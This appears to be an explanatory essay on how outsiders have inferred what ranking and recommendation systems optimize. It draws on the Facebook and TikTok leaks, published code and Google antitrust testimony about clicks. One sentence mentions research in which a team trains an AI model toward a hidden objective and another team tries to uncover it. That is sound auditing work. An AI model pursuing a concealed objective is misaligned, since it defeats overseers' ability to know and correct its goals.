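# How Outsiders Have Inferred the True Objectives of Ranking and Recommendation Systems

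## What a ranking system optimizes and what outsiders can see

A ranking system is software that selects items for a user and puts them in order. Such systems produce Facebook's Feed, TikTok's For You page, YouTube's recommendations, Google's search results and Amazon's product suggestions. Amazon built the first widely known large-scale recommender in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, but social media companies mostly waited until the 2010s, according to Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By 2016, just before Instagram introduced ranking, its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. Few people reach the bottom of a ranked list, so in practice the items at the top are what the platform shows them.

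Companies describe ranking in general terms ("relevant", "valuable", "interesting") and have seldom disclosed what the software maximizes. Journalists, researchers, courts and regulators have tried to work it out from outside, and their answers can sometimes be checked against internal records that surfaced later. People who ask what companies train AI assistants toward face the same kind of problem, with far less history to draw on.

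A ranking system's objective is hard for outsiders to infer, partly because it is secret and partly because engineers use the word "objective" for several different things within one system. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how a feed is made.

### How the software assembles a feed

No company can score every item it holds each time someone opens an app, so ranking runs in stages, from the methods that need the least computation to those that need the most. *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) describes the stages at Facebook using an invented user, Juan. The software first collects everything that Juan's friends, groups and followed pages have posted since his last login. It adds older posts he never got to, and posts he did see that have since started a conversation among his friends. After checks for problematic content, a small, fast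 model cuts these candidates from more than 1,000 to about 500. Larger neural networks then score each of the 500 separately, and a final pass reorders them for variety, so that Juan does not get one video after another.

Other companies follow the same plan with different numbers. At Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video and live-streaming company, a retrieval model picks hundreds of candidates from billions, and later stages choose the best dozen (Cao, Xu and colleagues, *Pantheon*, 2025). The description published with X's code (X, 2026) lists two sources of candidates for the For You feed: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts from other accounts that resemble what the user has engaged with. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked or muted accounts. The software scores the rest, lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly,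 adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, and keeps the highest-scoring posts. Another filter then removes deleted posts, spam and violent material.

Some items appear on screen for reasons other than their score. In a comparison of feed designs for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Laura Edelson, Frances Haugen and Damon McCoy give the examples of advertisements, voting information and "heated" videos on TikTok. Leaked documents use the term "heating" for staff pushing chosen videos into the feed until they reach a set number of views. An outsider looking at a screen cannot tell a heated video from one that the scoring selected.

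Scoring starts with predictions of what the user will do. Each time the software shows an item, the company's logs record whether the user took each possible action, such as clicking, watching for a long time or swiping away, as a 1 or a 0. A neural network learns from these records to estimate the probability of each action for a new pairing of user and item. Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If the user clicked, the penalty is about 0.11 for a predicted click probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a prediction of 0.1. After billions of these adjustments, the network is in effect extrapolating from what similar users did with similar posts.

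A model's *prediction target* is the action or state it learns to predict. X lists fifteen. Most are forms of engagement, meaning recorded user activity such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time, but four are negative reactions: marking a post "not interested", blocking the author, muting the author and reporting the post. Meta, Facebook's parent company, says Facebook's Feed uses over 100 prediction models. Some predict what other people will do, such as how many further comments a post will attract if the user shares it. Others predict opinions. Facebook asks a sample of users whether a post was worth their time and trains a model to predict the answer for everyone else.

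### From many predictions to one score

Predictions conflict. In the Facebook example, Juan is more likely to like a friend's running video and more likely to comment on an article about the Milky Way, and only one of them can come first. The *ranking formula* is the rule that settles this by turning all the predictions for an item into a single number. In its general form it is a weighted sum:

Score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

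Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is that action's *ranking weight*, a number that engineers choose. X gives its formula in this form, with negative weights for blocks, mutes and reports.

This example uses two invented posts, a friend's photo of a dog and a neighbor's complaint about parking charges, and an invented formula with three actions.

| Action | Ranking weight | Dog photo: probability | Dog photo: points | Parking complaint: probability | Parking complaint: points |
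|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Reply | 12 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Hide | −20 | 0.001 | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.20 |
| Score | | | 0.30 | | 0.33 |

The complaint ranks first, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo and ten times as likely to hide the complaint. If the reply weight drops from 12 to 10, the photo scores 0.28 and the complaint 0.25, so the photo ranks first. The two posts tie at a reply weight of 11. Someone who sees the complaint on top can conclude that the reply weight exceeds 11 only if they already know the other two weights and all six probabilities. Without those numbers, several formulas can fit the same feed.

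The example also shows why a weight alone is a poor measure of importance. A reply counts twelve times as much as a like, yet likes contribute more to the photo's score because they are so much more common. Other rules can also change the ranking after the formula is applied. If the neighbor already has a post higher up and a variety rule halves the complaint's score to 0.165, the photo moves back ahead with every weight unchanged.

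Production formulas are messier. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. They describe the core as typically a weighted sum of engagement predictions, often with hundreds of further terms and context-dependent adjustments. Some of those terms score an item's quality regardless of who is viewing it. Some formulas also multiply predictions together. Cao and colleagues give a simplified example that adds 1 to both the click and long-view predictions, raises each result to a tunable power, and multiplies the two together. The formula also adds a further prediction to that product.

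Choosing the weights takes a good deal of judgment. Cao and colleagues call setting them by hand the accepted practice in the industry. Kuaishou's engineers could have a computer use millions of logged examples to search for the weights that scored best on a metric, but someone had to define the metric. In the paper's illustration, the metric counts accuracy on clicks twice and accuracy on long views five times, and experts pick these numbers to reflect business importance. The weights that scored best on logged data did not necessarily do best with live users, so the engineers went back to adjusting them by hand.

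Newer systems have begun to eliminate the formula, or at least to move it to another part of the system. In its live-streaming service, with 400 million daily users, Kuaishou replaced the formula with a neural network that outputs one score. Training still uses weights to set how much errors on each action count toward the total penalty, and Cao and colleagues found the choice of those weights crucial to the result. Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues (2026) report in *Gryphon-v2* that a single model at Yandex Music replaced more than 15 candidate generators and the rankers behind them. Its final order is still a fixed-weight sum of predicted scores, but the model learns those scores by imitating a larger model, which puts them one step further from anything a user did. *GenPage* (2026) describes a Netflix model that builds the entire homepage, which the company tested against its usual stages.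 According to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026), such generative models for now more often supply candidates to a separate ranker than replace the whole sequence. Where they do replace it, someone who obtains the code that runs the feed may find no list of weights in it.

### Four meanings of "objective"

Suppose the app with the dog photo sells advertising. Its engineers train a model to predict whether a user will reply to a post, so replying is a prediction target. They give that prediction a weight of 12 in the ranking formula, which raises posts that are likely to draw replies. They first test the weight for two weeks on a random sample of users, and they keep it because more of these users open the app each day than in a comparison group. Daily use is the *launch metric*, the measurement the company uses to decide whether to keep a change. The company cares about daily use because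 each visit is a chance to show advertisements, and advertising revenue is its *business goal*.

Reply predictions, a weighted sum, daily use and revenue are all defensible answers to the question of what this app optimizes, and evidence for one leaves the others open. An auditor who shows that quarrelsome posts rise in the feed has learned something about the formula, but hasn't shown that anyone at the company wants quarrels, or even that the company wants replies for their own sake. If the next experiment shows that cutting the reply weight from 12 to 6 brings in more daily users, the engineers will cut it and quarrelsome posts will sink, while the launch metric and the business goal stay the same. Knowing the business goal doesn't reveal the formula either, since a memo that names revenue as the goal is compatible with a reply weight of 12, 2 or zero.

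Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar hierarchy from inside the industry. The bottom level combines the predictions and the formula. The next level is launch experiments, which typically run one to two weeks, followed by comparisons over six to twelve months with a group of users who never received a team's new features. Companywide figures such as revenue and daily active users are at the top. The long comparisons are a separate level because short and long experiments can give opposite results. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms in its formula. After a month they were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts viewed, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-like, watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks, then recovered and rose within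 three months.

The formula and the launch metric have also conflicted in documented cases. In early 2021 Facebook used surveys to train models that recognized posts users considered "bad for the world", and engineers used the models to demote such posts. The first successful version suppressed objectionable posts, Narayanan writes, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker one. Someone who studied only the resulting feed would find a mild demotion and, without seeing the experiment that explains it, might conclude that the classifier worked poorly or that the company had little interest in it.

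Measures of use can also move in opposite directions. When YouTube shifted from clicks toward watch time in 2012, clicks fell at first and retention later rose. Edelson and colleagues note that time spent on Facebook fell when the platform turned toward comments and other active responses in 2018. So a drop in one usage figure is weak evidence that a company has stopped pursuing usage. Engineers may also judge a new ranker by figures it doesn't predict. *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (He, 2025) reports that a new score-combining model at Kuaishou raised time spent in the app by 1.39% and a seven-day measure of continued use by 0.196%.

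Companies want to know which ranking weights maximize long-run retention, but even insiders may not have a clear answer. Experiments large and long enough to tell can cover only a small part of the possible combinations, and statistics from ordinary use mix the effect of the feed with differences between the people using it. Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to estimate this best. A ranking weight is therefore often a guess, possibly a wrong one, about what will serve the business goal.

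### What outsiders can see

An outsider can record the items on a screen and their order. Some user actions are public, such as the number of likes on a post, and users can record their own. Companies also make public statements about their systems. Meta's page on Feed ranking lists dozens of input signals and groups the most-used predictions by how well they indicate that a post is valuable to the user. Predicted sharing is in the top group, and predicted commenting is in the next one down. The page gives no weights and lists the predictions alphabetically within each group. Meta deliberately discloses less about the signals that push problematic posts down, to make evasion harder.

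Outsiders do not see the candidates that failed to make the screen, so they cannot tell whether a missing post never entered the pool, was caught by a filter, scored badly, or was displaced by the variety rule. The items they do see are also a skewed sample. If a feed shows only items whose quality score and engagement prediction add up to more than 1, an item with a quality of 0.1 needs an engagement prediction above 0.9, while an item with a quality of 0.9 needs a prediction above only 0.1. Among the items shown, low quality will go with high predicted engagement even if the two are unrelated in the full pool. Cunningham and colleagues warn against inferring the relationship between quality and engagement from the items users saw, or from a simple comparison with a chronological feed.

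Companies also hide the predictions, and most hide the weights. X is an exception, having added its working weights to its published code on 13 August 2026, as Antipov reported in the Russian-language *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). Even when outsiders know the formula, they cannot work out much of what it does without the trained models and the experiment results. The code that Twitter (now X) first released in 2023 multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023), Narayanan cautions that this does not mean two to four times the audience. A higher score changes who sees a post, and their reactions change later predictions, so the gain in reach could be less than twofold or more than fourfold. Only the company could know the actual gain, and only if it had run the experiment.

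### Routes of inquiry, and four questions for each

People have investigated the hidden part in several ways. Employees have leaked internal documents, including the Facebook papers that Haugen took from the company. Courts and regulators have compelled companies to hand over records and testify. Companies have published research papers, source code and, occasionally, weights. Auditors have set up sock-puppet accounts, usually run by software, that imitate users and record what the platform shows them. Real users have donated records of what they saw and did. Other researchers have compared the ranked feed with a baseline feed, which is what the user would have seen without the ranking, often posts from followed accounts in chronological order. The extra exposure that an item gets under the ranking is called its amplification. Statisticians have worked backward from the items shown to the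 formula that might have produced them. Researchers who study AI assistants can also run a test with a known answer, in which one team trains a model toward a hidden objective and another tries to find it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) sorts technical audits by what each is good for. It recommends reading code to find out what a system optimizes, but warns that effects are hard to see in code. To find out what people encounter, it recommends sock-puppet accounts and records from real users, but warns that a sock puppet is at best a stand-in for a person. The methods that need no cooperation from the company thus start from the system's output, and using them to support a claim about the formula or the launch metric requires at least one further inference.

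Four questions help to judge how well a method worked. The first is whether it identified the right signal, which in the invented app means replies rather than, say, anger, which may merely accompany them. The second is whether it got the direction right, so that replies raise a post and hides lower it. The third is whether it recovered the weight, at least relative to the others. "Replies count for more than likes" is a real finding, but it fits a ratio of 2 as well as 12, and in the worked example those two ratios put different posts on top. The fourth is for what period the answer held. Twitter released its code on 31 March 2023 and had already updated its published weights once by the time Narayanan published his commentary on it. An audit that took a year to collect its data could average over several formulas and describe none of them, and an internal document that seems to contradict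 it may simply date from a different month.

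## Leaked internal documents

In 2021, employees of Facebook and TikTok leaked documents about how their companies' feeds score posts. The Facebook documents contain the point values, the dates of several changes to them, and staff arguments about them. The TikTok document contains a scoring equation and the goals behind it. Later leaks concerned Google Search, in 2024, and AI assistants, but the Facebook and TikTok documents bear most directly on what a feed optimizes.

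### How copied files become evidence

Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 to work on civic misinformation. She browsed Workplace, the internal network where staff post and comment much as the public does on Facebook, and photographed documents with her phone, which was less likely to arouse suspicion than downloading them or taking screenshots. Business Report's *This is how Facebook whistle-blower Frances Haugen took documents from Facebook* (2021) attributes this account to her legal team, who also said that a large share of the staff could open most or all of what she took. The collection therefore contains many research notes, proposals and discussion threads, but probably few documents that Facebook restricted to a small group.

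At a conference, Haugen and Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal described how she searched for documents, and Hendrix (2022) published the transcript as *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect*. Her search widened during her last three weeks at the company, which she spent in Puerto Rico, where Horwitz visited her. He could not ask for particular documents, but he asked what mattered and why, and Haugen said his questions helped her focus. She cared most about countries where Facebook is, for many people, the whole internet.

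The Journal took about four months to begin publishing. Its reporters called former employees, who were more willing to talk once they learned the reporters had already seen their work. Asking the company is the most direct way to authenticate a document, but it can expose the source. Haugen's lawyers warned her that Facebook could see who had opened each document and would identify her as soon as reporters asked it for comment.

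The first article appeared on 13 September 2021. Haugen had given the Journal permission to publish the documents in full, but it chose not to, so at first readers saw only what its reporters had selected from the documents she had selected. Deccan Herald's *Inside the big Facebook leak* recounts that in October she offered redacted copies to 17 other American news outlets, while a parallel group worked in Europe. Each outlet did its own reporting, according to The Columbian's *Just what are the Facebook Papers, anyway*, and a shared publication date of 25 October gave Facebook's press staff time to answer.

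Popular Science reported that the copies sent to Congress had the names of users and lower-level employees redacted. The redactions protect people who never chose to become public figures, but they also hide how much authority an author had. Many of the "papers" are posts and comment threads, often written off the cuff by people who had no part in the decision under discussion, as a former Facebook integrity worker explained in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*. A note that sets out final weights for a named half-year deserves more trust than a comment beneath it, but reporters didn't always distinguish between the two.

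Facebook criticized how the documents were selected, not their authenticity. *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, by its head of global affairs (Clegg, 2021), accused the newspaper of "cherry-picking selective quotes" and argued that a company can seriously consider a researcher's idea and still reject it. John Pinette, a communications executive whose posts Gruber (2021) reproduced, called the leak "a curated selection out of millions of documents" and pointed out that staff share unfinished work and debate options.

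### Points for "meaningful social interactions"

In 2017, comments, likes and reshares on Facebook were falling, and people had been posting less about their own lives for years. In January 2018 the company announced a major change to its News Feed. *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018), written by the head of News Feed, said that ranking would now favor posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being and expected time on Facebook to fall. According to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), leaked memos and training videos show that the decline in engagement was a second motive. The two motives could coexist. In one training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, and also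 said that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

Facebook called its new measure meaningful social interactions, or MSI. An internal note of 21 December 2017 gives the values for the first half of 2018, which Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reported for CNN:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
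| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

To count as significant, an interaction needed at least five different tokens (roughly, words) or, for shares and messages, a photo or video. Facebook could multiply the points by a figure for closeness, which was 0.5 if the two people merely belonged to the same group and 0.3 if they were strangers. A significant comment from a stranger earned 9 points and one from a fellow group member 15. Hagey and Horwitz, working from the same leak, reported that an RSVP was worth 30 points. Neither article explains the discrepancy, and the two teams may have read different versions.

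The staff had little more than a month to choose these numbers. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. The answers suggested that who was interacting mattered more than the type of interaction, and that many people placed little value on having their posts reshared. The team also used experiments in which some posts received a few more likes and others a few more comments to estimate how many original posts people would go on to write. The points therefore partly reflect both users' opinions and how well each kind of feedback kept people posting.

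A Facebook spokeswoman defended the process to CNN, citing a "significant amount of internal and external research" and three tests on subsets of users before launch. She denied that MSI was a "sea change", saying that ranking had already counted likes, comments and shares. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society replied that the surveys, as the note describes them, did not ask about the content of posts or comments. Someone can value comments from friends in general and still dislike the arguments they see when ranking gives comments a high weight.

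The December note labels these points as weights for a metric, and Hagey and Horwitz describe a point system for measuring success, around which Facebook organized the feed. The points were not the full ranking formula, which had many other terms. In the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) found that the weight on live video could reach 600 until Facebook capped it at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021.

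The documents also show that Facebook staff valued MSI at least partly for its effect on usage. In tests from August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved "daily active people", Facebook's count of daily users. A research note from November 2019 credits MSI with gains during 2018 in daily users, revenue and time spent looking at the News Feed. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, but the two measures may cover different things or different months. Where MSI did not help, Facebook adjusted it. In April 2018 staff found that it was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September they had identified 11 countries for a mixture of MSI and more video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions", meaning visits.

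Facebook still judged new launches by their effect on MSI, its "meaningful social interactions" metric. One part of the ranking system, "downstream MSI", raised posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. Facebook reduced its effect on civic and health posts in spring 2020, after tests showed that this curbed false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, proposed extending the change. In an April 2020 memo, she reported Zuckerberg's answer: he was open to testing, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The memo is unusually direct evidence about a launch metric, though the wording is Stepanov's.

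Facebook had been receiving warnings since 2018. That summer its data scientists surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. In the fall Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained that divisive posts were outperforming others. One post about white people had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. A November 2018 memo reported that links to BuzzFeed drew more clicks when the comments beneath them were more negative, and that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. In April 2019 researchers recorded that a Polish party's posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, and that the party blamed the new ranking.

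This evidence is uneven. The surveys and the click analysis come from Facebook's own data, although negative comments and clicks can be correlated without one causing the other. A party's social media team reported the Polish figure to Facebook's researchers. The team was describing its own conduct, and a party that has become more hostile has reason to blame an algorithm. The figure is no more reliable for appearing in an internal file than if the party had given it to a newspaper.

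### The weight on emoji reactions

In 2016, Facebook added five reactions to the like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. Search Engine Journal's *Facebook Reactions Now More Important Than Likes* quoted Facebook's February 2017 announcement that the feed would weigh reactions "a little more than Likes". TNW's *Facebook now ranks your ❤️️’s above your ?’s* (2017) also reported that reactions would count slightly more than likes, and that all five would count equally. Merrill and Oremus found that the internal weight of a reaction that year was five times that of a like.

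The public statement was correct that reactions counted more than likes and that all reactions counted equally, but "a little more" concealed how much more. The rarity of reactions is a weak defense of that phrase, because they were still common enough for a large weight to matter overall. A 2020 document lists 63 billion likes a week, 11 billion love reactions and 429 million angry ones. At five points each, love reactions alone would yield 55 billion points, nearly as many as all the likes.

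By the same arithmetic, anger would yield about 2 billion. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post's headline left readers thinking Facebook had singled out anger for promotion, when love and sadness carried the same weight. The objection is fair as to intent, but small totals can still matter if they are concentrated on particular posts, and staff had worried about this. One employee asked whether the new weight would bring "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content" (Nieman Lab, 2021). In 2019 the company's data scientists found angry reactions to be "much more frequent" on posts with civic and health misinformation, toxic posts about civic matters and low-quality news. Users who reacted angrily did not necessarily want more such posts. Zuckerberg had once publicly encouraged people to use the angry reaction to show dislike, at a time when using it made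 the feed show more of the same.

The weights changed as follows, with a like always worth 1:

| Period | Angry | Love and sad | Haha and wow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018, after a first cut | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, after a second cut | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From about September 2020 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

Techdirt corrected the Post but wrongly described the 2018 cut as applying only to anger. Merrill and Oremus state that it covered every reaction.

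Between those changes, staff made other proposals that were not adopted. From July 2019 they circulated plans to reduce the value of several reactions to that of a like or to zero, and a later version kept love and sad at four. The company dropped the plan to apply such measures worldwide at the last minute. A staff member wrote afterwards that "the voice of caution won out", meaning caution about treating emotions differently. Further research in 2020 found that users consistently disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts. The final proposal document, dated 31 July 2020, shows that staff had also asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. An analyst working backward from the feed might recover the zero, but could not learn from the feed that public relations had influenced the choice.

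After Facebook cut the weight on the anger reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and their activity did not fall. Merrill and Oremus credit the zero weight. However, Facebook also raised the weights on the love and sad reactions and stopped counting single-character comments in the same round of changes, and the article does not explain how the data scientists separated the effects. In October 2021 Facebook spokesperson Dani Lever confirmed that the weight on anger was still zero, so both a leaked document and a company statement support that one number.

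### TikTok's "Algo 101"

The TikTok leak consists of a single document, "TikTok Algo 101", which engineers in Beijing wrote for colleagues without technical training. Smith described it in the New York Times article *How TikTok reads your mind* in December 2021. According to *What makes TikTok tick*, the employee who leaked it was disturbed that the app distributed content that could encourage self-harm.

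A TikTok spokeswoman confirmed that the document was genuine. The Times redrew the diagrams and did not publish a copy, which left other reporters with little to check. Pixel Envy's *That Secret TikTok Document Obtained by the New York Times* reports that Zeyi Yang of the news site Protocol soon found a guide with the same formula, in the same words, that had circulated on Chinese platforms since January 2021. Its writers had hidden the app's name, but the clues pointed to Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart. The match supports the leak's authenticity but makes it harder to tell how much of the text describes TikTok in particular, since the leaked version at one point refers TikTok staff to a launch procedure that the two apps share.

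The document names daily active users as the "ultimate goal". Smith reports that the system optimizes for two closely related metrics, retention (whether a user comes back) and time spent. There are four broader aims: user value, long-term user value, creator value and platform value. The equation, as Gizmodo printed it, is:

Score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

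Each P is most naturally read as a predicted probability, E as the expected viewing time, and each V as a ranking weight. The formula is the same weighted sum that other platforms use. Julian McAuley, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego who reviewed the document for the Times, called the description "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff". FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021) quotes him crediting TikTok's success to its volume of data and its willing audience, and noting that the document gives little detail on how the predictions are made.

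The published equation gives neither values nor units for V. The units matter because playtime is a duration rather than a probability. If a video has an expected playtime of 20 seconds and the weight is 0.01 per second, playtime contributes 0.2 points. If the engineers measured playtime in minutes, the equivalent weight would be 0.6 per minute and the feed would be the same.

The equation has other gaps, as one would expect in a primer for non-engineers. It has no penalty for skipped or reported videos, no term for retention, and no term for creators, although creator value is one of the four aims. TikTok may have pursued retention by choosing values of V that brought people back in experiments, or through terms left out of the primer. The primer calls its equation "highly simplified" and the real one "much more complicated", but with the same logic. The Wall Street Journal's test accounts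 had recently pointed to viewing time as a strong signal, which is consistent with the playtime term but does not establish its weight.

### Selection, dates and deployment

Pinette's complaint about a curated selection is stronger against some claims than others. If a note lists a significant comment at 30 points, an unseen document might supersede the note but cannot change what it contains. The complaint is stronger against the claim that executives habitually put engagement ahead of safety, because that claim depends on how often they accepted fixes as well as how often they refused them. Haugen was looking for harm, so her documents cannot establish that rate.

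Later releases have let outsiders check some of the reporters' choices. In 2022, after a review by a committee that included Edelson and McCoy, Gizmodo began publishing parts of a cache of internal documents. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues put the cache at more than 1,300 documents in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*. GIJN's *Introducing FBarchive* describes a searchable archive that Harvard researchers opened in October 2023, with more than 800 documents in about 20,000 images. The researchers left the names of top executives visible. Gaps remain in the material most relevant to ranking objectives. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin report in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* that Gizmodo withheld the first and third of five notes in a series on the MSI metric because they contained sensitive information about the company.

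Leaks also go out of date. Haugen left Facebook in May 2021. In August, before the first article appeared, Facebook announced wider tests of a feed that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts. Anyone who cited 30 points as the current weight for a comment that autumn was using a value set for the first half of 2018. A source can avoid this problem by showing reporters a live system. A TikTok employee did so for a BBC documentary, according to a story republished by MyJoyOnline, but the internal dashboards showed user complaints, not ranking weights.

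Leaked documents do not always make clear whether Facebook put a change they describe into effect. In April 2019 the company introduced a mechanism to demote posts that drew a disproportionate number of angry reactions, but Merrill and Oremus could not establish from the documents where the mechanism applied or what it did. Another document, about p(anger), evidently the predicted probability of an angry reaction, has "[LAUNCH]" in its title, but Cameron and colleagues describe it as an internal test.

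A ranking rule could be fully in effect and still not work as intended. Facebook often demoted a bad post by halving its score, which usually pushed it far down the feed because the average post scored a few hundred. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion, so they stayed at the top of the feed even after being halved. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," a colleague wrote. In one leaked file, an employee laments the loss of an internal tool that had helped staff understand why a given post ranked where it did.

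## Evidence obtained by courts and regulators

Courts and regulators can force a company to hand over private records, and they can question the people who wrote them. In a US antitrust trial in 2023, a Google vice president and a former Google engineer confirmed under oath that people's clicks in Google Search change the order of later results. Website consultants had argued this for about a decade, and Google's spokespeople had dismissed it.

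### What legal compulsion adds to a document

In a US civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its employees under oath before trial, a process called discovery. Lawyers then choose a small part of the material as exhibits and call witnesses. The complaint that opens a case may quote internal records, but it contains only one side's allegations. A finding is a conclusion that a judge or jury reaches after hearing both sides. Regulators can demand information without going to court. The European Commission, for example, can fine a large platform up to 1% of its annual worldwide turnover for supplying incorrect information.

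A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, and a company that withholds documents risks penalties from the judge. Employees who posted on Facebook's internal network did not expect to answer for their comments in this way. Lawyers can also ask witnesses what they meant by something they wrote. Eric Lehman, a longtime engineer on Google Search, wrote in a 2020 slide deck that "Learning from logs is the main mechanism behind ranking", referring to Google's records of what users do. In September 2023, Lehman testified that the deck was a "cheer-up presentation" for a logging team stuck at home during the pandemic, and that an important later system used no user data at all (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2023). Without this testimony, a leaked copy of the slide would have looked like a plain statement of fact.

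The questions lawyers ask depend on the legal claim. The US government accused Google of protecting a monopoly by paying phone makers, browser developers and wireless carriers to make it the default search engine. The court found that Google had broken the law in this way, as the judge recalls in his later opinion on remedies, *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025). The government argued in part that the payments deprived rivals of the user data they needed to improve. Its lawyers therefore asked a great deal about clicks, but they did not need to establish how much a click counts relative to a link or a matching word. The government also stood to gain if clicks seemed essential, and Google stood to gain if they seemed to be one factor among many.

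Much of the evidence stays secret. When the questioning of Lehman turned to sensitive matters, the judge closed the courtroom, and the public transcript has more than twenty blank pages at that point. An email thread from June 2016, released as Lehman (2023), shows greetings and signatures but little of the text between them. Courts sometimes lift redactions later, as happened with parts of the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint against Amazon.

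### The dispute over clicks in Google Search

Rand Fishkin, who co-founded the search-marketing company Moz, ran several click experiments between 2013 and 2015. SparkToro's *Queries & Clicks May Influence Google’s Results More Directly Than Previously Suspected* describes one from 30 April 2014. One of Fishkin's blog posts ranked seventh in the United States for a particular search, as it had a week earlier. Fishkin tweeted about it at about six in the evening, and followers ran the search and clicked on the post. Google sent the post 228 visits that day, compared with 7 the day before. By nine o'clock it ranked first.

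Fishkin warned that the tweet might also have brought the page new links, which could have raised its ranking even if the clicks had no effect. The page ranked between sixth and ninth in Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, South Africa and Ireland, and Fishkin suspected that most of the clicks had come from the United States. A local jump is consistent with an effect of local clicks, but the comparison is rough because Fishkin had no earlier rankings for the other countries. The test also covered only one page on one evening, which was too little to establish whether clicks had raised the ranking.

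Gary Illyes, who often answered website owners' questions for Google, said in 2019 that theories about click-through rates and dwell time (how long a visitor stays on a page) were "generally made up crap". Search Engine Land's *How Google will shift resources to media search* reported the remark and noted that Google had long denied using such behavior as a direct ranking signal. Later that year, another representative, Martin Splitt, answered a question about dwell time and similar measures with "We're not using such metrics", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Another Google Says We Don't Use User Behavior As A Ranking Factor* (2019). Search Engine Land's *AMA with Google’s Gary Illyes* records a different answer from Illyes at a conference in Austin. Asked whether Google used click data in ranking, Illyes said "Technically, yes", because one system, RankBrain, learned from past searches.

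Lehman testified that Google acknowledged using clicks to evaluate its search engine but tried to avoid confirming that it used them to rank results, because people who knew might fake clicks to promote their sites. In a presentation, Lehman had told Google researchers to discuss clicks only with people who needed to know, and had called the public position "debatable". On the stand, Lehman said Google had tried to avoid an outright denial while "not encouraging the belief that we do". Splitt's answer and Illyes's first one went further than this approach. Lehman also said that "pretty much everybody" already knew.

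### What the engineers described

In October 2023, Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president, explained how Google ranks search results. Google first uses its index, a list of which words occur on which pages, to find tens of thousands of pages that match the search. It then scores these pages using a group of signals and keeps several hundred. Machine-learning models adjust the scores of the remaining pages.

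Navboost, one of the signals in the middle stage, dates from about 2005 and stores the clicks that followed past searches. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), Nayak confirmed that it covers all searches from the previous 13 months, down from 18 months before 2017. When the government's lawyer suggested that Navboost reduced the candidates to a few hundred, Nayak objected that many pages have no clicks and that Navboost was "by no means the only factor", since links, matching words and location also count at this stage. A related system, Glue, does similar work for the other items on a results page, such as maps and answer boxes. In testimony that the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) quoted in its trial slides, Google's own expert witness, Edward Fox, said that Glue combines clicks, hovers, scrolls and swipes into a common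 measure. Lehman, an engineer who had spent years on Google's ranking system, had not been sure that Google even logged hovers.

Two sets of notes from early 2025 give more detail. They record calls in which Google engineers briefed an expert witness, James Allan, with Google's outside lawyers present. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) describes Navboost as a lookup table of how often users click a given page after a given search, with separate counts by location and device type. The separation by location fits what Fishkin saw in 2014, although the notes describe the system more than ten years later.

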